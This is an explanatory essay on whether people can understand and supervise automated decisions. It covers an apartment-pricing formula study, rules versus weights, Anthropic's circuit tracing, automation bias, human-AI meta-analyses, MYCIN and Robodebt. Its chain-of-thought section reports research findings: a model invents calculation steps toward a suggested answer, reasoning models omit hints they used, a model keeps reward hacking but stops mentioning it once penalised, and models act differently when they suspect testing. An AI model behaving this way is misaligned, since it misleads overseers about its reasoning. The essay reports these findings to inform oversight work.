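The model predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. A second version of the model added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula, and others saw only the features and the resulting price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

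In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before they saw it. Those who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors of any group, and those who could see the eight-feature formula made the largest. Seeing the formula therefore helped people predict the model only when the formula was short.

Noticing mistakes was different. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom even if the apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives

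$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too much. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was in front of them. The table shows what happened in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model | Correcting its price for the odd apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Best with the visible two-feature formula | Worse with a visible formula |
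| Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | Best with the visible two-feature formula | Worse with a visible formula |
| People give their own price before seeing the model | 1,000 | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Some people get a warning about odd apartments | 800 | Not tested | Worse with a visible formula, but no clear difference after a warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The last two experiments support this, because the disadvantage disappeared when people had already looked at the apartment or when a message told them it was unusual. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind, may also have played a part. In the first two experiments, people who couldn't see the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. They therefore underestimated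 its prediction, which may have kept their own estimates sensible.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people also learned from the visible formula to value apartments as the model did. Participants who had seen the two-feature version began to give prices close to the model's prediction before they saw it. This is useful for pricing an ordinary apartment, but people who learn to add $350,000 per bathroom are also learning the model's mistake.

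The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a judge who reads three short rules will notice what is missing from them. But the participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 for the task. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, so the formula made it easy for someone looking for faults to find one, even though it hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. A bank could therefore have an auditor examine the model before anyone uses it, and ask loan officers to look at the applicant before they look at the model. Other experiments have tested how far people in such jobs accept wrong advice.

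### Rules and weights compared directly

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules with weights, which the earlier studies had not done. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, using six measurements for each. They then approximated each network with a decision tree and, separately, with a list of weights like those in the apartment formula. In the main study, 340 people saw the tree, the weights or both.

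Participants had to predict the network's answer and, in a second task, change one measurement so that the answer would change, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to do. They did each task both with the explanation in view and from memory.

Neither format was better overall. Weights helped more with the wines, where each measurement pushed the result fairly steadily in one direction, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. But people predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules instead of reading them, which was less of a problem with the weights.

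A preliminary study in which 24 students thought aloud suggests why. Someone using a tree has to remember which measurement comes first, what the threshold is, and where each branch leads. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72, and a mistake like that can send a person down the wrong branch. Students who saw weights often forgot the exact numbers, but it was frequently enough to remember that a wide mushroom counted towards one type and a tall one towards the other.

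Changing the network's answer was harder than predicting it. An applicant can see from the bank's written rule that she needs a ratio of 3, but with the small learned model she would have to do the algebra that produced 2.62. Some students did this kind of calculation when they could see the weights, but none managed it from memory. Others repeated their previous change, which was the least effective strategy in the main study.

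Earlier comparisons also disagreed, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the task and the data. This is a problem for the general claim that people understand rules more easily, but less so for Boucher's example, a program that actually runs on its rules. In their study, both formats only approximated a network, so even a participant who understood the tree perfectly would sometimes have been wrong about the network.

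People's opinions of an explanation are weaker evidence of understanding than their performance. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, 11 praised comparisons with similar applications, and 8 praised lists of important features. Participants could have made these comments without understanding the system, and the language-model judges in the circuit study were just as sure of their preferences.

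People can predict an AI's decisions well and still misunderstand its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people explanations that highlighted the features behind an AI's decisions, and made some of the explanations less accurate. People whose explanations were only 70 or 55 per cent correct predicted little better than chance. But some of those who predicted well still described the AI's rule incorrectly. A loan officer might likewise predict nearly every refusal because she thinks the model uses income, when it uses something that usually goes with income. She would find out only when an applicant came along for whom the two didn't match.

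### Tracing a computation through a language model

All these experiments gave people a description short enough to read. A large language model has no such description, so some researchers try to work out what it is computing from the inside. Anthropic published one method in March 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The difficulty is that a single number inside the model rarely stands for one thing, because the model uses it in many unrelated contexts. The researchers therefore proceed in steps:

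1. They train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. For the model Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features.
2. They look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove those that contribute little, which leaves a diagram of the main routes from the prompt to the answer.
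4. They go back to the original model, suppress or add some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output Sacramento. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram alone, because the researchers changed a supposed cause and got the expected effect.

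They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. It used two routes instead of adding the units and carrying a one, as children learn to do. One route estimated the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and adding the tens. That method gives 95, but the researchers' trace showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing them. As Lipton points out about human reasons, the process that produces an explanation may be separate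 from the one that produced the answer.

The model's account would do no harm to a user who wanted to know whether 95 was right, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know when the model might get a sum wrong. She would look for errors in carrying, when she should look for cases where the rough estimate is too far off.

The trace is incomplete. Anthropic reported that even for short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that it gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. A person needed several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, and modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The experiment with 36 and 59 is good evidence that this route exists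 in one model, but it doesn't show how the model does arithmetic in general, let alone how it would decide on a loan.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

Reading what a model writes while it works on a problem would be much quicker. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 produce a long text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it shows what influenced the answer.

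Anthropic's tracing work included a case where a model's written steps did not match how it reached its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that they had got 4 themselves. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote down steps that looked like a calculation and arrived at 4. According to the trace, it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to find a cosine that would produce it.

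Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers A without a hint, but C when the question includes a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The note has probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the note. They used six kinds of hint, including one that presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access.

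Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a reader couldn't treat detail as a sign of honesty.

In another part of the study, the researchers trained a model in environments where it could earn a high reward by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

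A bank that used a language model to assess loans could add a similar check to its postcode test. If a new postcode changed the decision but the written reasoning discussed only income, the bank would know that the reasoning had left something out.

Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites two studies from 2026 by Hong and Roth, in which a model's written reasoning helped others predict its answers to altered questions much more than a list of important features did. An explanation can help with prediction and still leave out something that influenced the answer, just as the school method correctly predicts that the model will answer 95.

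Models could also use the hints easily without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made this objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave models tasks so hard that the models had to work through them in writing. The models then struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they had considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. This is reassuring about complicated plans, but less so about a simple bias against a postcode, which a model can apply without any written steps.

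Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor could catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, because the model often stated its intention to cheat. They then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed this intention. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Training a model to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less informative.

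The models behind these percentages have long since been replaced, so the figures should not be applied to the models of late 2026. The general problem remains. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. One difficulty is that recent models often consider whether they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its reasoning during an evaluation may be a poor guide to what it will do or write in real cases.

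## Experiments on people who supervise automated decisions

People who approve or watch automated decisions are meant to correct the machine's mistakes. Long before machine learning was common, researchers began testing in control rooms and cockpits whether people can do this. The results are mostly discouraging, and much of the difficulty arises with any machine that is usually right, whether it follows written rules or has learned from data.

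### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants. She wrote that designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them from the system. But designers could automate only the tasks they knew how to automate, so operators were left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including the hardest one, taking over when something went wrong.

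Operators need practice to take over a process, and automation deprives them of it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. She may also have little idea what the plant is doing when she has to take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but nobody can do that in an emergency. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

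Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in computers that follow fully specified rules. A company installs such a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, but this also means that a person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to make human judgement the final test.

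Boucher's point about readable rules is therefore of limited help to a supervisor. A patient person can read a tax program's rules but can't recalculate a million returns overnight. Readable rules are more useful to an auditor with a week to study them than to a clerk who must approve the next result in ten seconds.

### Losing track of the system

People who don't control a process directly tend to notice failures later and handle them less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, link it to lapses of attention, too much trust in the computer, fading skills and a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next.

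Psychologists use "out of the loop" more broadly than policy writers do. They count someone whose task is to accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop, because she no longer does the work herself. A clerk who confirms every parking permit may therefore be out of the loop in this sense, even though Boucher would count her as in it.

One of their examples is a Boeing 747 that lost engine power gradually over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not realise anything was wrong until the autopilot failed. The plane then fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

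In 1995, Endsley and a colleague published an experiment in which an expert system helped people with a navigation task, at several levels of automation, and then failed. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept made a major difference. The researchers thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively processing the system's output. Since the aid was an expert system, neither machine learning nor unreadable weights can explain this loss.

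Kaber and Endsley wanted to know which parts of a task people should keep. They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each part could go to a person, a computer or both, and from these combinations they chose ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students then tried to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the task required planning. In some trials, the automation failed three times at random moments and the students had to work manually for a minute.

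The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate the options. But Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people had more difficulty recovering after a failure when they had no part in carrying out the plans, so the arrangement that worked best in normal operation prepared them poorly for failures.

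A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments of this type. It measured how consistently results rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29). The trade-off was steepest between systems that only analyse information and systems that choose an action. Six experiments compared these two types, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The figure for those two was −0.90.

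At the bank, a program that shows the loan officer an applicant's income ratio and past defaults only analyses information, while one that shows "refuse" selects an action. The officer can approve or reject the application in either case. If the meta-analysis is right, she will be better prepared for failures of the first program, which leaves her to reach the decision herself.

It is uncertain how far such results apply outside the laboratory, since the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether data like these can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones. Research on partly automated cars is also inconsistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note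 that some studies found drivers' mental workload to be less than ideal, while others found it much the same as in manual driving.

Sometimes the person supervising has no time to react. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in this way. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Better training could not have made that warning useful. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system.

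### Automation bias

A loan officer has much more time to act than a pilot who must stabilise an aircraft. Her difficulty is disagreeing with the program when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to miss problems that the machine has not reported and to follow its instructions when other evidence contradicts them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of mistake. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they followed a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons in response to certain events. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to report 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The researchers planned these mistakes in advance, so no learning was involved.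 They also told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more mistakes of both kinds.

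Students who used the aid still did better than those who worked alone, getting an average of 88.67 out of 100 events right, compared with 83.68. But a machine that simply followed the aid's instructions would have got 88 right, so the students' supervision added only 0.67 of an event. On average, they corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 mistakes and went wrong on 4.97 of the 88 events where it was right.

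Skitka then tried several remedies with another 144 students. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no difference, perhaps partly because the researchers had also given that person multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they had to verify each instruction didn't significantly help either, nor did showing the word "verify" next to it. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. This training did not reduce the number of unreported events they missed. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots working in pairs also showed the bias.

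### When a reviewer adds mistakes

A reviewer can make the results worse even if she catches many mistakes, because she may also overturn decisions that were right. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the bank's program makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all. She catches 30 per cent of the wrong decisions, which is 60, and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 right ones, which is 98. The number of mistakes after her review is

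200 − 60 + 98 = 238

The bank would have made fewer mistakes without her, although she leaves 99 per cent of the right decisions alone. To break even she would have to catch 98 of the 200 mistakes, or 49 per cent. In general, her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

share of wrong decisions she catches > share of right decisions she overturns × (right decisions / wrong decisions)

A more accurate program makes this harder for her because it leaves fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn. The table assumes that she always overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

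| Program's mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Right decisions she overturns | Share of the mistakes she must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95 | 19% |
| 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 50 | 99.5 | Impossible, since she adds more than there are to catch |

The person supervising the program would have to become more careful as it improved, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that she will become less careful, even if a law requires her oversight. As mistakes become rarer, the work becomes more monotonous and she gets less practice at spotting them.

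The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. In the original example, she removes 60 mistakes and adds 98, so her review is still worthwhile if the mistakes she removes are on average at least 1.63 times as harmful as those she adds. This could easily be true in an office that stops people's benefits, where wrongly cutting off a family is much worse than paying someone for an extra month. A bank might also want a person there to answer applicants' questions, even if that person doesn't improve the figures.

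Skitka's results fit the same formula. The aid was right on 88 events for every 12 it got wrong, and the students erred on 5.6 per cent of the events it got right. They therefore had to correct 41 per cent of its mistakes to match its accuracy. They corrected 47 per cent, so they were barely more accurate than the aid.

### People working with AI

More recent experiments have usually paired a person with an AI adviser and compared the pair with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as a difference in standard deviations, so that studies of doctors reading scans can be compared with studies of online workers judging hotel reviews.

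On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. If only accuracy mattered, it would on average have been better to let whichever was more accurate, the person or the AI, decide alone. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, there was an average gain of 0.19, though that could have been due to chance.

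The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
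| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone would get 27 wrong and a person using the AI would get 31 wrong, so people added four more mistakes than they removed. In the bird task, they removed 17 more than they added. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI than people who are bad at it. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

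That result is awkward for anyone who wants a person to check a machine because the machine is so capable. AI models have improved greatly since the last of these experiments, so there are probably many more tasks now that AI does better alone. One shouldn't apply the figure of 0.54 directly to today's systems, because the results varied enormously between experiments and much of that variation is unexplained. But better models give little reason to expect that supervising them has become easier.

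The results also varied with the type of AI, but the experiments may also have used different tasks and participants, so they don't settle whether people supervise rules better than learned models. A fair test would give similar people the same cases and equally accurate advice, either from rules or from a learned model. The experiments with Endsley's expert system and Skitka's scripted aid didn't make that comparison, but they do show that people can fail to supervise systems that don't use machine learning.

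### Professionals with biased advice

People often propose human oversight as a protection against discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who recruit staff or work in banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

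To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, then decided how much to pay back. The professionals then acted as either employers or lenders and chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or paid back more money.

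About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest had advice from one of two kinds of learned model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models did not have this information. The researchers told people with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow advice from the fair models as from the generic ones. When they decided alone, they tended to favour women. With the fair models they favoured neither sex, and with the generic ones they tended to favour men. The generic advice also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair advice didn't reduce bias over nationality.

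Gaudeul and colleagues think this was closer to the opposite of automation bias. Even when the model rated one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. The researchers call this reluctance to follow advice "algorithm aversion". The professionals ignored a lot of good advice and still absorbed some of the bias. A weak influence can have this effect because a small push against women in each of many decisions adds up, even if no single decision looks suspicious.

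Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred German applicants were also more likely to choose them. This effect was about equally strong with a fair model, a generic model or no model. The professionals did not use the fair model's advice to discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had worried might happen.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants discussed how they made decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were not willing to challenge company guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. A bank that relies on its staff to notice unfair advice should therefore not assume they will act on what they notice.

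The experiment has limits. The professionals earned a few euros for choosing between strangers on the basis of six characteristics, and none of them met an applicant or had to defend a decision. Better evidence is scarce. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, write that few experiments yet compare the fairness of people, AI and people assisted by AI.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Baum and colleagues argued, using the case of Herbert and his hiring system, that an explanation should help a supervisor recognise bad advice. The European experiment comes close to testing this, because the professionals could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. In the researchers' example, the generic model gives two plus signs for being a man and two minus signs for being a woman. The professionals still followed the generic model's advice as often as the fair advice.

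Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its advice and those in which it didn't. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. They suggest that researchers give less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to how people and the AI divide the work.

Explanations may still be useful. The meta-analysis measured overall performance, which could stay about the same if an explanation made people more suspicious and led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Timing may also matter, since seeing the formula in the apartment experiment was no clear disadvantage when people had looked at the apartment first.

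Like the apartment formula, an explanation may also be more useful for finding faults in a model than for making decisions with it. A plus sign next to "male" is obvious evidence to an auditor checking for discrimination, but a recruiter trying to pick the faster worker can take it as a useful hint.

### Conditions that help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments tested it under poor conditions. Many participants were students or online workers with little training, and nobody had chosen the cases that most needed a person. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly think that designers need to find better ways of combining people and AI, not that combining them is a bad idea.

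Choosing the cases is probably the most promising change. Suppose the bank's program marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 120 of its 200 mistakes. The loan officer reviews only those, and is no better at it than before. She catches 30 per cent of the 120 mistakes, which is 36, and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 880 right decisions, which is about 9. The total is now

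200 − 36 + 9 = 173

The officer who raised the number of mistakes from 200 to 238 has now lowered it to 173 while reviewing a tenth as many cases, so she can spend ten times as long on each one. If that let her catch 60 per cent of the mistakes she saw, the total would fall to 137.

These figures are also illustrative, but there is some evidence for the idea. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. There is less evidence for dividing up a task so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments whose designers had done this in advance. On average, the person and the AI together did 0.22 standard deviations better than either alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

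Both kinds of loan program can select cases for the officer to review. The learned model could send her everyone with a score close to the cutoff of 0.75, including the applicant who scored 0.731. The rule-based program has no score, but it could send her everyone who earns between 2.5 and 3.5 times the repayment. Neither program would send her an unusual applicant who was far from its cutoff.

Training has the clearest experimental support, though the benefit was modest. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but telling them to verify everything had little effect. Bainbridge also recommended that operators practice regularly by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. At the bank, loan officers could decide some applications themselves before seeing the program's recommendation.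 This would keep them in practice and let the bank compare their decisions with the program's.

Bainbridge also thought that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise the person can't trace where their reasoning and the computer's began to differ. This is a good argument for written rules in some jobs, provided there are few enough rules and the person has time to read them. A hospital might accept the loss of speed for a treatment plan, but it would be unacceptable for airbags.

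A supervisor also needs the authority to disagree and a way to find out whether she was right. The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said that without feedback they couldn't judge how well they or the AI were doing. In response, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends clear guidelines, training, continuous monitoring of the decisions, and giving supervisors data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test these sensible proposals, but it showed that professionals without this support failed to prevent discrimination, which is some reason to try it.

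An organisation can test how well its staff supervise automated decisions, and The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the law should require such tests. A bank could give its officers old applications with known outcomes, together with the program's advice, and count how many of the program's mistakes they catch and how many of its correct decisions they overturn. It should keep these tests separate from daily work, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if managers deliberately make it fail more often.

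If officers review only the decisions that the program marks as uncertain, the bank also needs to check a sample of the rest. In the example above, the other 9,000 decisions include 80 mistakes that no officer sees. If an officer reviewed 450 of those decisions at random, about four would be mistakes. Even if she caught only one or two, the bank would learn that the program can be wrong about decisions it does not mark as uncertain.

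## Systems in use, with and without a person deciding

The experiments on supervision lasted an hour or two, and their results had no serious consequences for anyone. Real systems run for years, and the organisations that own them decide how much their staff can see and whether anyone has time to look. Each combination of technique and role has a well-documented example: a medical adviser from the 1970s, an Australian debt scheme, a Dutch fraud model, and the AI agents that programmers use today.

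### MYCIN: written rules, with a doctor deciding

Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN, the program that advised doctors on infections, as his doctoral project at Stanford in the early 1970s. He and his colleagues turned the knowledge of infectious disease specialists into rules, several hundred of them by the end of the decade. According to one of these, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, it is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. When a second rule pointed to the same organism, MYCIN combined the two certainties:

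combined certainty = first + second × (1 − first)

If the second rule had a certainty of 0.5, the result would be 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. People supplied the rules and also these numbers, which were the specialists' estimates and were not fitted to patient records.

Doctors who used MYCIN made the treatment decisions themselves. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a record of a session from June 1978, opens with a notice that the program is "designed to advise you" on the choice of treatment. The doctor typed in laboratory results and answered questions about the patient, MYCIN proposed drugs, and she decided whether to prescribe them. The answer to a "WHY" question included the conditions that MYCIN had already established and those it still had to check, and she could type "HOW" to see which rules had led to a conclusion. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could therefore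 find the step she disagreed with but, as Clancey complained, not the medical reason behind it.

In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) reported that MYCIN performed well at choosing antibiotics for blood infections. In an early evaluation, experts approved about 75 per cent of its recommendations. The experts disagreed with each other so much that the team wondered whether any prescriber could do much better.

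*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of people. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten patients with meningitis. MYCIN and eight people each recommended a treatment for every patient, and the treatments that the patients' own doctors had ordered were counted as those of a ninth human prescriber. Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber received 80 judgements.

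| Prescriber | Share of judgements that found the treatment acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Trainee specialist | 60% |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% |
| Hospital resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN's treatments also covered every treatable organism. It beat the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, so it is fair to conclude that it did about as well as the experts. That is still a striking result for a list of rules. The scores were also strikingly low, with the judges rejecting more than a third of the treatments even from MYCIN, the highest scorer. A respectable specialist would therefore often have agreed with a doctor who overruled it.

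The evaluation measured MYCIN alone, although the team meant doctors to read its advice and then decide. Judging by later experiments with AI advisers, a doctor using MYCIN might have done better than either alone, or might have rejected good advice and done worse. Nobody found out, because MYCIN never entered routine use.

MYCIN had readable rules, expert-level results and a person in charge, but a busy doctor still had little reason to use it. The obstacles were mostly practical. MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor doesn't always know in advance which kind a patient has. It ran on a large research computer that few hospitals could have afforded. A consultation could take half an hour at a terminal, much of it spent typing in results that the hospital already had on file. People also worried about who would be liable if the advice was wrong.

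### Robodebt: written rules, with nobody deciding

In 2015 the Australian government introduced the scheme now known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Public servants designed it and ministers approved it. The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally gave a total for the year. The scheme's central rule was to divide this total by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

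Suppose an invented worker, Mia, earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no earnings. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The real rules were more complicated, but the mistake works the same way:

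- earnings for the year = 13 × 1,500 = A$19,500
- average per fortnight = 19,500 / 26 = A$750
- benefit due on that average = 550 − 0.5 × (750 − 100) = A$225
- supposed overpayment = 13 × (550 − 225) = A$4,225

Mia owes nothing, but the rule treats her as if she had been earning A$750 a fortnight while she was unemployed. The rule would have been right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so a designer who tested it on people with steady jobs would have seen nothing wrong. But people who claim unemployment benefits mostly don't have steady jobs all year.

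Staff had used averaging before in limited circumstances, but they had normally investigated a mismatch first, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Under the new scheme, Mia received a letter about the mismatch, with a request to confirm or correct the figures online. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the system calculated a debt from the average. No member of staff had to open her file, where the dates of her claim would have made the mistake obvious.

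At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 of these letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. If an officer needs an hour to check a case properly, 20,000 a week would keep 500 officers busy full time. Most of the expected savings depended on not employing them. This left the checking to people like Mia, who had less information than the officers and no training.

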